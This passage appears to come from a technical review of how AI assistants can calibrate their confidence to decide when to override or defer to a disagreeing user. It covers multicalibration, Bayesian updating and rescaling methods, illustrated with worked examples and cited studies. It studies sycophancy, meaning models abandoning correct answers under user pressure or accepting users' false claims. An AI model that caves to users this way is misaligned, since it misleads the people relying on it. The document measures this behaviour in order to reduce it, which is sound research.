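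An assistant can reason well and still reach a wrong answer, because reliable sources are sometimes wrong. Careless users are also sometimes right, so Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time. A developer who counts right answers will penalise Sonnet 5 for trusting a source that the test described as trustworthy when that source is wrong. To avoid this, the developer should make the sources in a test right about as often as their descriptions imply.

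The models' deference doesn't seem to be mainly an attempt to please the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Prompts that warned the models only about the user's opinions also made them follow reliable sources less. Across models and prompts, the drop in deference to the user and the drop in following reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87.

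Shapira and colleagues found a similar link inside two older open models. They used examples of sycophancy to identify 1,000 weights, out of billions, and set them to zero. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. General abilities hardly changed, so broad damage to the models is an unlikely explanation.

Training against sycophancy can also make a model less likely to correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on how often they abandoned right answers under pressure without evidence (the cave rate) and how often they corrected wrong answers when given a reference note (the correction rate). They then trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure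 lowered its cave rate by 32.9 points but also lowered its correction rate by about 50 points. On a set of mathematics problems, training the same model to accept evidence raised its correction rate by 15.0 points and its cave rate by 11.7.

The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. On questions about less well-known people and things, training the same model to resist pressure cut caving by 41.9 points and raised correction by about 10. Training for both aims improved both rates on three of the four datasets for Llama 3.1, but on only one for Qwen3 8B, which had resisted pressure best before training. For cases where a user's claim competed with a passage, He et al. reduced a model's attention to the claim and increased its attention to the passage. This raised the model's use of the passage from 44.0% to 58.2% and lowered its agreement with the user from 22.5% to 5.5%.

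A developer therefore can't take a lower cave rate as proof that a change worked. Ma and colleagues' test also paired wrong answers only with genuine evidence, so a model could pass by accepting every note it received. Adding misleading notes on questions the model had answered correctly would expose a model that does this.

### When an objection makes the assistant more accurate

An objection can help even if it contains no information. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions. After every answer, right or wrong, the user said that it seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure.

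Let a be the model's accuracy before the objection, c its correction rate and k its cave rate. The objection puts right a share (1 − a)c of all answers and spoils a share ak. Accuracy stays the same when these shares are equal, which gives the break-even accuracy:

a = c / (c + k)

The objection helps a model below this accuracy and hurts one above it. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct, so it needs a wider gap between c and k to benefit from the objection.

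Lee also varied the maximum number of tokens in the model's reply to the objection. MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and ARC contains school science questions.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Cave rate | Correction rate | First accuracy | Break-even | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | 65.8% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | 66.0% | 76% | +5.7 |
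| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 70.2% | 63% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | 70.5% | 77% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | 85.9% | 93% | +3.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | 76.6% | 74% | −1.2 |

Objections left the Qwen models' accuracy about the same or lower when replies were short, but clearly raised it when replies were longer. This was mainly because the models could work through the question again and corrected far more wrong answers. OLMo's loss is small enough to be chance. On MMLU, OLMo never changed an answer when Lee made it answer without reasoning, but it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers when it gave long replies. A test that allows only a letter or a short sentence could therefore badly misestimate how often an assistant that normally explains itself corrects wrong answers and abandons right ones.

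The objection contained no evidence, so the extra accuracy came from the second attempt. A developer might get some of the same benefit by making the assistant check its answer before showing it to the user. The assistant would then have fewer errors to correct when a user objected.

For real disagreements, a should be the share in which the assistant starts out right, which is 0.6 in the running example. With score B's rates (c = 0.875 and k = 0.25), the break-even point is 78%, and deferring on topic Y raises the number of right answers from 600 to 800. If leaving a wrong answer in place does twice as much harm as losing a right one, the break-even point becomes 2c / (2c + k). For OLMo on ARC, this raises the break-even point from 74% to 85%, well above the model's initial accuracy.

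### A gate that knew too little

Lee also tested whether a prediction of correctness could limit caving without preventing corrections. Lee used steering, which added a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations to make it more likely to keep its first answer. To save computation, Lee had the model give its second answer without reasoning. When steering was always on, Qwen3-4B's cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but its correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy stayed the same.

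A gate then turned steering on only when it predicted that the first answer was right. Some versions also pushed the model towards changing its answer otherwise. The gates predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.81, almost the same as score B's, but the best gate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. A perfect gate, given which first answers were right, raised it by 6.9 points. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding gains were 1.0 and 1.5 points, so steering could do little for that model even with a perfect gate.

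The AUROC alone doesn't explain Qwen3-4B's result, since score B earns 350 of a possible 600 points with the same AUROC. Steering prevents caving on 6.1% of right answers and blocks correction on 12.3% of wrong ones. If those rates held at every confidence level, steering the model to keep its first answer would help only when that answer had more than about a 2/3 chance of being right (12.3 / (12.3 + 6.1)). A gate that selected 75% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong ones, as score B does, would then gain about 2.5 percentage points at the model's accuracy of 66%.

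The gain was probably much smaller because the rates varied with confidence. In Lee's other tests, the right answers that models abandoned tended to be those they had been less confident about. The right answers that a gate rates as very likely correct will therefore mostly be ones the model would have kept anyway. The right answers most in need of protection get ratings similar to those of wrong answers. A developer should measure AUROC separately on the cases where the rule would change the assistant's final answer.

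A model can abandon an answer despite high confidence in it. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% confidence. If applying an override rule means keeping such an answer, the developer also has to make sure that the final reply states it.

### Errors that come from the input

A confidence score taken after the objection can also fail if the model has accepted false information from its input. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each of several options without writing out any reasoning. They gave it logs of people joining and leaving projects and asked which projects one person now belonged to. When the mistakes were Jev's own, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.83) and was well calibrated (ECE 0.03).

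The researchers then added a one-line summary that left out the person's latest change. Jev chose the summary's outdated answer in 61% to 100% of the cases that offered it, even though the full log contradicted it. The AUROC for detecting these errors was 0.53, barely better than chance. When the log contained exactly two changes for that person, the AUROC was 0.26, which means Jev tended to be more confident when the summary misled it.

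A user's false claim could have the same effect on an assistant's score. For example, an assistant that accepts a user's misquotation of a contract may be very confident in an answer that follows from it. Yang and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they used artificial logs and didn't include users who disagreed. A developer can test it by including false evidence and calculating AUROC separately for the errors that evidence causes. Comparing the scores before and after the user's objection would also show whether the user's claim raised the assistant's confidence.

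Checking the input worked better than relying on confidence. Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95% of outdated summaries when it could reason in writing, compared with 74% when it had to answer immediately. The assistant should therefore check any evidence the user supplies against the original document or another source before computing the score for the override rule.

### How far a user's claim should move the model

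Bayes' rule determines how much an objection should change the assistant's confidence. The assistant starts with a probability that its answer is right, then compares how likely the objection would be if the answer were right with how likely it would be if the answer were wrong. If the objection is equally likely either way, the probability should stay the same. For example, Lee's users challenged every answer, so the fact that they objected should not change the assistant's confidence.

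Suppose the assistant is 90% confident on a question with two possible answers, and the user, whose errors are independent of the assistant's, is right 70% of the time. The user would then reject a right answer 30% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. After the objection, the assistant's probability should be

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

which is still above the threshold of 2/3, so the assistant should override. If the user is right 95% of the time, the probability falls to 0.32 and the assistant should defer. This is the formula for accuracy in disagreements, applied to the assistant's confidence on a single question.

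Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used Bayes' rule to test models on questions without agreed answers, such as moral judgements. They asked each model for the probability of a claim X before and after some evidence E, and for the probability of that evidence if the claim were true and if it were false. From these they calculated what the model should have concluded:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

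They compared this with the probability the model stated after seeing the evidence. They then repeated the question with a third party, identified only by a common first name, supporting the claim, and again with the user supporting it. They counted any extra movement when the user replaced the third party as sycophancy. It was small for Claude Haiku 4.5, equivalent to moving from 70% to 71%, but for Llama 3.2 1B it was equivalent to moving from 70% to 88%.

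The user's opinion usually increased a model's error when the model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, and reduced it when the model had reacted too weakly. For Haiku 4.5 the two effects nearly cancelled out, so its average error hardly changed. Atwell and colleagues don't count the reductions as better reasoning, because the user's opinion moved the model in the right direction only by accident.

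The method doesn't require known correct answers, which makes it useful for questions of judgement, but a model can be consistent with its own probabilities and still be wrong. The calculated standard also leaves out the user's opinion, even when the user knows the subject. An override rule should include the user's reliability, estimated from graded cases in which users rejected right and wrong answers.

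## Checking calibration within groups of questions and users

Score A is calibrated overall only because its underestimates on topic X cancel out its overestimates on topic Y. Multicalibration prevents this by requiring calibration within each specified group.

### Correcting a score group by group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to protect against unfair discrimination. Suppose a lender gives every member of a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. If that figure matches the community's average, it is calibrated, but the lender turns away members who could repay. If the lender's data can identify those members, multicalibration can include them as a separate group, and the figure then fails because it is too low for them.

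Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, brought the idea to language models. They measure the error in a group g by squaring the gap between score and accuracy at each score level v, then averaging over the group:

error(g) = Σ_v (n_gv / n_g) × (v − accuracy_gv)²

Here n_g is the number of cases in the group, n_gv is the number of cases in the group with score v, and accuracy_gv is the share of those n_gv cases that the assistant got right. With N cases in total, a score is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if (n_g / N) × error(g) is at most α in every group.

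The basic algorithm needs a list of groups and a set of cases that someone has marked right or wrong:

1. For each combination of group and score level, calculate the gap between score and accuracy. A case counts in every group it belongs to.
2. Square the gap and multiply it by the combination's share of all cases.
3. Find the combination with the largest product and replace its score with its measured accuracy.
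4. Repeat with the new scores until every group is within the tolerance.

The repetition is necessary because groups can overlap, so correcting one can disturb another. The process still ends. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the product from step 2, and the score can't fall below zero.

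Suppose a developer runs the algorithm on score A, with topics X and Y as the groups. Each topic has a score of 0.6, a gap of 0.3 and half the cases, so the product for each is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. The algorithm changes the score on X to 0.9, which lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.195. It then produces score B by changing the score on Y to 0.3, which lowers the Brier score to 0.15.

The algorithm then stops, although the 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones on topic X still share a score of 0.9. It can separate them only if the developer adds a group that contains more of one than the other. The algorithm never changes the score of a case that belongs to no group. In a small example by Fedorova and colleagues, one such case keeps its score of 0.2 although its true probability is 0.6. A developer can avoid this by including a group that contains every case.

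The developer also can't require calibration in every possible group, because one possible group is the assistant's wrong answers, and the score would be too high there. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore use only groups that someone could identify from the available data before knowing the outcomes. Questions about topic X from specialists form such a group if the assistant can recognise specialists.

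### Lay users and specialists

Suppose that 100 of the 500 disagreements on topic X were with specialists, rather than the 50 assumed earlier, and that the other 400 were with lay users. If the assistant was right in 60 of the disagreements with specialists and 390 of those with lay users, it was still right in 450 of the 500 overall.

| | Disagreements | Assistant right | Accuracy | Points if it overrides |
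|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic X, lay users | 400 | 390 | 97.5% | +370 |
| Topic X, specialists | 100 | 60 | 60% | −20 |
| Topic Y | 500 | 150 | 30% | −550 |

Score B is 0.9 for everyone on topic X, so the assistant overrides the specialists and loses 20 points. Deferring to them would raise its total from 350 to 370. The assistant is right more often than the specialists, but only 60% of the time, which is below the threshold of 2/3. If a wrong override lost only 1 point, overriding the specialists would gain 20 points.

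To correct score B, the developer adds "specialists on topic X" to the list of groups. The gap for this group is 0.3 and the group has a tenth of the cases, so the squared gap times the group's share of cases is 0.009. The algorithm lowers the specialists' score to 0.6. Only the lay users on topic X now have a score of 0.9, so the algorithm raises their score to 0.975 without a separate group for them. The two corrections lower the Brier score from 0.15 to about 0.139, but only the specialists' correction changes what the assistant does.

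Whether the algorithm corrects the specialists' score depends on the tolerance α. With α = 0.01, it would leave the score at 0.9, because 0.009 is already within the limit. At that tolerance, a group with a tenth of the cases can have a typical gap of over 30 percentage points between score and accuracy and still pass. The original definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is stricter on small groups because it requires accuracy to be within α of the score for all but a fraction α of each group, whatever the group's size. A developer who uses the squared version should therefore check the error in each small group separately.

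### Finding groups for a language model

Unlike bank records, which may list a customer's age and income, chat messages have no labels to group them by. Detommaso and colleagues created groups either by clustering prompts with similar meanings or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was about mathematics or was ambiguous. Groups can also use information about the user, as long as the system has that information when it computes the score.

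They tested four language models on six sets of questions. The basic algorithm had a worse Brier score than ordinary calibration without groups on all six because it *overfitted*, adjusting scores to chance patterns in small combinations of group and score level. An improved version corrected larger ranges of scores at a time and stopped when the Brier score on separate data no longer fell. It beat ordinary calibration on five of the six sets, but only slightly. On the MMLU exam questions, for example, its Brier score was 0.225, compared with 0.230 for ordinary calibration.

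The improvement within topics was often much larger. On medical questions, the average squared gap fell from 0.055 with ordinary calibration to 0.006 with the improved algorithm, roughly equivalent to a gap shrinking from 23 points to 8. The improved algorithm did better on 12 of 16 topics and worse on the other four, including religion and political science. The models are old and small, and no user disputed their answers, so the gains may not be the same size for an override rule.

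Errors can also cancel out within a topic. Fedorova and colleagues found an example when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered questions about computer security. After multicalibration by topic, 87 answers had scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average score was 76.1% and their accuracy was 74.7%, so the score looked well calibrated. But in 34 of these answers, the model's written reasoning included several plausible options, and only half of those answers were right. Accuracy on the other 53 was 90.6%. If these had been disagreements with users, overriding the user in all 87 would have earned 21 points, while deferring in the 34 uncertain cases would have raised the total to 38.

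Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on features of the written reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty, took back an earlier claim or checked a step. Another language model labelled each piece of reasoning. The table gives Brier scores on answers held out of the calibration data. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and TriviaQA and PopQA contain factual questions.

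| Groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary calibration) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%, while calibration within topics stayed about as good. On three of the four sets, reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone. The exception was PopQA, where the question's topic seems to have mattered more.

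The method needs the written reasoning to have a stable relationship with the score's errors, but the reasoning doesn't have to reveal how the model reached its answer. The developer also needs access to the reasoning and to marked answers from similar questions. Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding a group can improve the score only if it reveals errors that the existing groups miss, and that even such a group can fail to lower the Brier score because it changes the order of the corrections.

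If a developer doesn't know which groups matter, the algorithm can work from a model's internal representation of each case. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for language models that judge which of two responses is better. Its method corrects errors that follow a pattern in the representation, even if nobody has named the affected group. Also naming the known groups reduces their error further, so the developer in the running example should still list specialists.

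### Calibrating to the user's own confidence

Users also differ in how sure they are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people who make a yes-or-no decision after seeing an AI's confidence. They assumed that a rational person who says yes at some level of confidence would also say yes if they or the AI were more confident. They proved that any such policy can be worse than the best possible one, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

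Their proof arranges cases without specifying the exact probabilities. Suppose doctors decide whether to treat 600 patients, and treating a patient who wouldn't benefit does as much harm as not treating one who would. Each filled cell in the table represents 100 patients and gives the share who would benefit from treatment.

| Doctor's confidence in treatment | AI says 0.5 | AI says 0.6 | AI says 0.9 |
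|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | – | – |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.9 | – |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The AI is calibrated, because the average benefit in each column equals the AI's confidence. The doctors' confidence is also informative, since the average benefit rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.7 down the rows. The best policy treats the patients in the three cells marked 0.9 and makes the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients. But when the AI's confidence is 0.6, a doctor who treats at medium confidence should, by the rule above, also treat at high confidence, where only 30 of 100 patients benefit. The best policy that follows the rule makes the right decision for 440 patients.

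This can happen because the AI is calibrated only on average across the doctors' confidence levels. A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily prevent this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the problem can arise even if the AI's confidence equals the true probability given all the information it has, because the doctor may have other information.

Multicalibration solves this problem if the groups are the levels of the human's own confidence. For highly confident doctors, the AI would then report 0.9 instead of 0.5, and 0.3 instead of 0.6. All its scores would be either 0.3 or 0.9, and treating whenever the score is above 0.5 would give the right decision for 480 patients. The AI has to take the doctor's confidence into account before it reports its own. An assistant could likewise give different scores for the same answer depending on whether the user is hesitant or certain.

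Calibration within each level is sufficient but not necessary. It is enough that the true probability never falls when the AI's or the human's confidence rises, a condition that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call *perfect alignment*. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that, under this condition, the best policy uses a cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of human confidence. This makes the policy easier to learn from experience. With three levels of human confidence and 100 possible AI scores, someone would have to learn three cut-offs instead of up to 300 decisions.

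#### Evidence from four tasks and a card game

The 2023 paper also looked at existing data on people who judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photos of cities and personal incomes with an AI's help. The AI's advice improved people's judgements on all four tasks, but people with advice did better than the AI alone only on the photos of cities. That task also had the best alignment between the AI's confidence and the people's. This is weak evidence that alignment caused the better result, because there were only four tasks and they differ in many other ways.

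Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, followed this up with an experiment in which 703 people each played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess.

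Three groups of about 100 people had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the game chose the 21 visible cards differently for each group. The first group saw a fair sample. The second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile's share of red cards and the AI's confidence. The third saw too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when it had less, so people tended to misjudge the direction of the difference. The largest violation of alignment was 0.06 in the first group, 0.10 in the second and 0.20 in the third.

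Among people whose first guess was not the best one for the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. The groups also saw different evidence, which weakens this comparison. The researchers compared people whose first guesses were equally good or bad, but that can't remove every effect of seeing misleading cards.

A fourth group gives a cleaner test of multicalibration. These people saw the same misleading samples as the third group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI within levels of human confidence, using data from another 302 participants. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people ended up with the best guess about two percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong for people whose first guess was already the best one and weak for the others. The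 gain was much smaller than the difference between the first three groups might suggest, though more data or finer score levels might have increased it.

### Testing whether a user adds information

A user who is less accurate than the assistant may still have information that the assistant lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a test for this. The developer chooses a class of models, such as all those practical to use, and then divides the cases into subsets in which none of these models can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. Alur and colleagues call the cases in such a subset *algorithmically indistinguishable*. If people's judgements still vary with the outcome inside a subset, those judgements contain information that the models lack.

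Suppose an assistant answers yes to 1,000 yes-or-no questions with a confidence of 0.7, and no available model can separate its 700 right answers from its 300 wrong ones. Users also say yes to 600 of the 700 and to 150 of the 300. The covariance between the users' answers and the truth is the share of cases where both are yes, minus the product of their separate shares:

0.6 − 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.075

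The covariance would be zero if the users had no extra information. Alur and colleagues prove that taking the human's judgement into account lowers the Brier score by at least four times the squared covariance. That minimum is 0.0225 here, and the actual reduction is 0.03, from 0.21 to 0.18. When a user disagrees, the assistant is right in 100 of 250 cases, so its confidence should fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and it should defer.

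Real models usually keep a little predictive power within each subset, so the test needs a margin. If the covariance between each yes-or-no model's predictions and the truth is at most α, then a covariance above √(α/2) between the human's predictions and the truth shows that no model in the class fully accounts for the human's information. With α = 0.01 the threshold is 0.071, and the users in the example are just above it.

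Alur and colleagues applied the method to eight AI models and three radiologists who looked for collapsed lung tissue in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were about as accurate as the models. But in 148 of the X-rays, 29.6% of the total, all eight models said that the condition was present. They were right in 106 of these and wrong in 42. The published rates imply the following results when a radiologist disagreed:

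| Radiologist | Disagreements | Radiologist right | Models right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 | 49 | 20 | 29 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The models were right in 72% of the 148 cases but in only 47% to 59% of these disagreements. With a threshold of 2/3, a rule that ignored the radiologists' views would override them, while a rule that used their views would defer. If both kinds of error did equal harm, deferring would gain one case each with radiologists 1 and 3 and lose nine with radiologist 2. The test can therefore show that a person has useful information without showing that the assistant should defer to them. The number of cases is small, and the correct labels came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may favour human judgements over the models'.

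In another experiment, people looked at photos of groups that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. An algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of human guessers was right 67.3% of the time. Among photos that the algorithm scored similarly, the human guesses still helped predict which groups had succeeded. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have ignored the human guesses.

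### Small groups, claimed expertise and identity

Narrower groups leave fewer cases to measure each one. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors' decisions about whom to admit to hospital were informative even among patients with the same score on a standard risk scale. But grouping patients who matched on all nine inputs to that scale produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. With so many groups, doctors' decisions will look informative in some of them by chance. The researchers reduced the number to seven by grouping patients whom simple decision trees couldn't usefully tell apart.

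The thousand disagreements would have the same problem. Two topics, two kinds of user, three levels of user confidence and ten score levels make 120 combinations, or about eight cases each. Even the 100 disagreements with specialists are too few to rule out a true accuracy above 2/3 when the measured accuracy is 60%. A developer should start with the few groups most likely to fall on the other side of the threshold, because other splits can reduce grouping loss without changing any decision.

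A chat assistant often knows a user's expertise only from what the user says. If some lay users on topic X claim to be specialists, the assistant will defer to people it should have overridden. Each false claim loses 0.925 points on average, since the assistant is right in 97.5% of disagreements with lay users. Deferring to the 100 real specialists gains 20 points in total, so 22 false claims among the 400 lay users would cancel the gain.

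The developer can define the group as users who *say* they are specialists and measure the assistant's accuracy in disagreements with them. The score already reflects the usual share of false claims. But if users find out that claiming expertise makes the assistant give way, more of them will claim it falsely, and the old measurement will no longer be accurate.

The user's confidence is also hard to measure, because a user who objects to an assistant has already seen its answer, and perhaps its confidence too. In the studies by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, by contrast, people gave their confidence before they saw the AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI displays, and that this made most participants' self-confidence less accurate. An assistant that needs the user's confidence should, where possible,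 ask for it before giving its own answer.

Details about a person's identity can also change how reliable a score is. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave nine models 2,364 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. They then added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both, which was not meant to affect the answer. They measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers. The table shows the results when the sentence said the patient identified as homosexual.

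| Model | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −7.2 | −5.5 | +32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3% | −2.9 | −2.6 | +29.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.4% | −3.1 | −0.1 | +10.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −1.4 | −1.3 | +6.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini became less accurate, but its confidence barely changed, so an override rule would have contradicted users just as often as before. Adding any sentence may account for part of the drop, because accuracy also fell by 1.4 points when the sentence said the patient identified as heterosexual. The difference between the two sentences was statistically significant for this model, but not for GPT-5.1's accuracy on these questions.

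The effect also appeared on open questions, where GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the patient identified as homosexual. In one case, it had correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease, but it attributed the failure to HIV once the patient was identified as homosexual. Nothing in the case supported that diagnosis, yet the model's confidence remained high.

Testoni and Calixto advise against simply deleting such details, because they are sometimes medically relevant and a model may infer them from other clues. A developer can instead ask the same questions with and without the detail and compare accuracy at each score level. If accuracy falls and the score doesn't, the cases that mention the detail should be a separate group.

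## Choosing a repair when the score fails a test

A confidence score that ranks answers well but gives wrong probabilities only needs rescaling. If a score ranks answers badly, the developer has to find new information about each answer or retrain the model.

### Rescaling a score that ranks well

*Temperature scaling* corrects confidence with a single number, T. It divides the log-odds of each score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), by T and converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The developer picks the T that makes the marked outcomes most likely.

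Score C is 0.99 on topic X, where the assistant is right 90% of the time, and 0.8 on topic Y, where it is right 30% of the time. The best temperature T is about 3.2, which lowers the scores to 0.81 and 0.61. At the threshold of 2/3, the assistant now defers on topic Y, and its total rises from −200 points to +350. However, ECE falls only from 0.295 to 0.20, because no temperature can move a score across 0.5. If a wrong override lost only 1 point, the threshold would be 1/2 and the assistant would still override on topic Y.

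*Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores down. Multiplying by 0.95 and subtracting 2.16 turns C's two values into 0.9 and 0.3, which gives score B. The fit is exact only because C has two values. With more values, the true accuracies may not follow the S-shaped curve that Platt scaling assumes.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the marked answers by score. Wherever a higher score has lower accuracy than the one before it, it merges the two and gives both their joint accuracy, repeating this until accuracy no longer falls anywhere. For example, if the assistant is right in 70% of the cases scored at 0.62 and 60% of equally many cases scored at 0.68, both groups get 0.65. Because it assumes so little, isotonic regression can fit chance patterns when there are few marked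 answers.

All these methods take little work once the developer has a set of marked answers, and Platt scaling and isotonic regression can remove most of the calibration error. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested both on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote calls to software tools. The raw score, which was the probability of the whole output, had a calibration error of 0.261 on a smoothed version of ECE. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.025 and isotonic regression to 0.021.

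### Why rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged

If a developer applies a strictly increasing function to every score, the scores stay in the same order and tied scores stay tied. Every right–wrong pair therefore keeps its result, so AUROC stays the same.

Isotonic regression differs slightly because it can merge scores, which creates ties. In an extreme case, this can remove all the information in a score. In the swapped version of B, the higher value has the lower accuracy, so isotonic regression merges the two values into 0.6, which produces score A. The developer should reverse the order of such a score before rescaling it.

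When a model chooses among several options, temperature scaling acts on the probabilities of all of them, so it can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose the chosen answer to one question has a probability of 70%, with the rest spread evenly over ten alternatives, and the chosen answer to another has 60%, with a single alternative at 40%. A temperature of 2 lowers the first to 33% and the second to 55%. To preserve the ranking, a developer can rescale only the chosen answer's probability.

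### Sampling more answers

Repairing a constant score like A requires information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the assistant answers each of the 1,000 disputed questions a second time, and the two answers match for 540 of the 600 right answers and 160 of the 400 wrong ones. The assistant is then right in 77% of the matching cases and 20% of the rest. Overriding the user only when the answers match earns 540 − 2 × 160 = 220 points, whereas score A earned nothing, and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

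In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured the gain on three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and 17 sets of questions. They compared stated confidence, agreement among samples, and the plain average of the two. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the most common answer. The table shows AUROC.

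| Score | Samples | Maths | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence ranked answers better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Two samples can only match or differ, so agreement alone leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals counted. The two signals also became more alike as the number of samples grew, which fits the small gains after the second sample.

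In maths, the combined score with two samples gained an average of 13 points over a single stated confidence. That gain is less certain than it looks in the table, because one of the three sets has only 60 questions. The gains on the two larger sets were 7 and 9 points. In law, AUROC was still only 0.68 after eight samples. Del and colleagues calculated AUROC within each set before averaging, so the gains don't come from telling easy subjects from hard ones.

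A second sample roughly doubles the computation, since a reasoning model has to work through the whole problem again. The combined score isn't a probability, so the developer still has to rescale it. In a chat assistant, agreement between samples needs rescaling even when used alone. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that confidence based on sampling was well calibrated in models trained only to predict text, but that both instruction tuning and written reasoning broke the calibration.

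A developer who can train part of the model can do the sampling once, in advance. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, sampled 20 answers to each training question and trained a small addition to the model to predict how much the answers would agree. They then adjusted the predictor using 1,000 questions whose answers they had marked for correctness. It reached about 98% of the performance they got with more than 560,000 marked questions, and it needs only one pass through the model. However, it estimates confidence before the model answers, so it can't use information that emerges while the model works out its answer.

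### Having the model check its answer

A self-check can take as little as one extra token. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two. On three sets of open-ended questions, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 across five open models.

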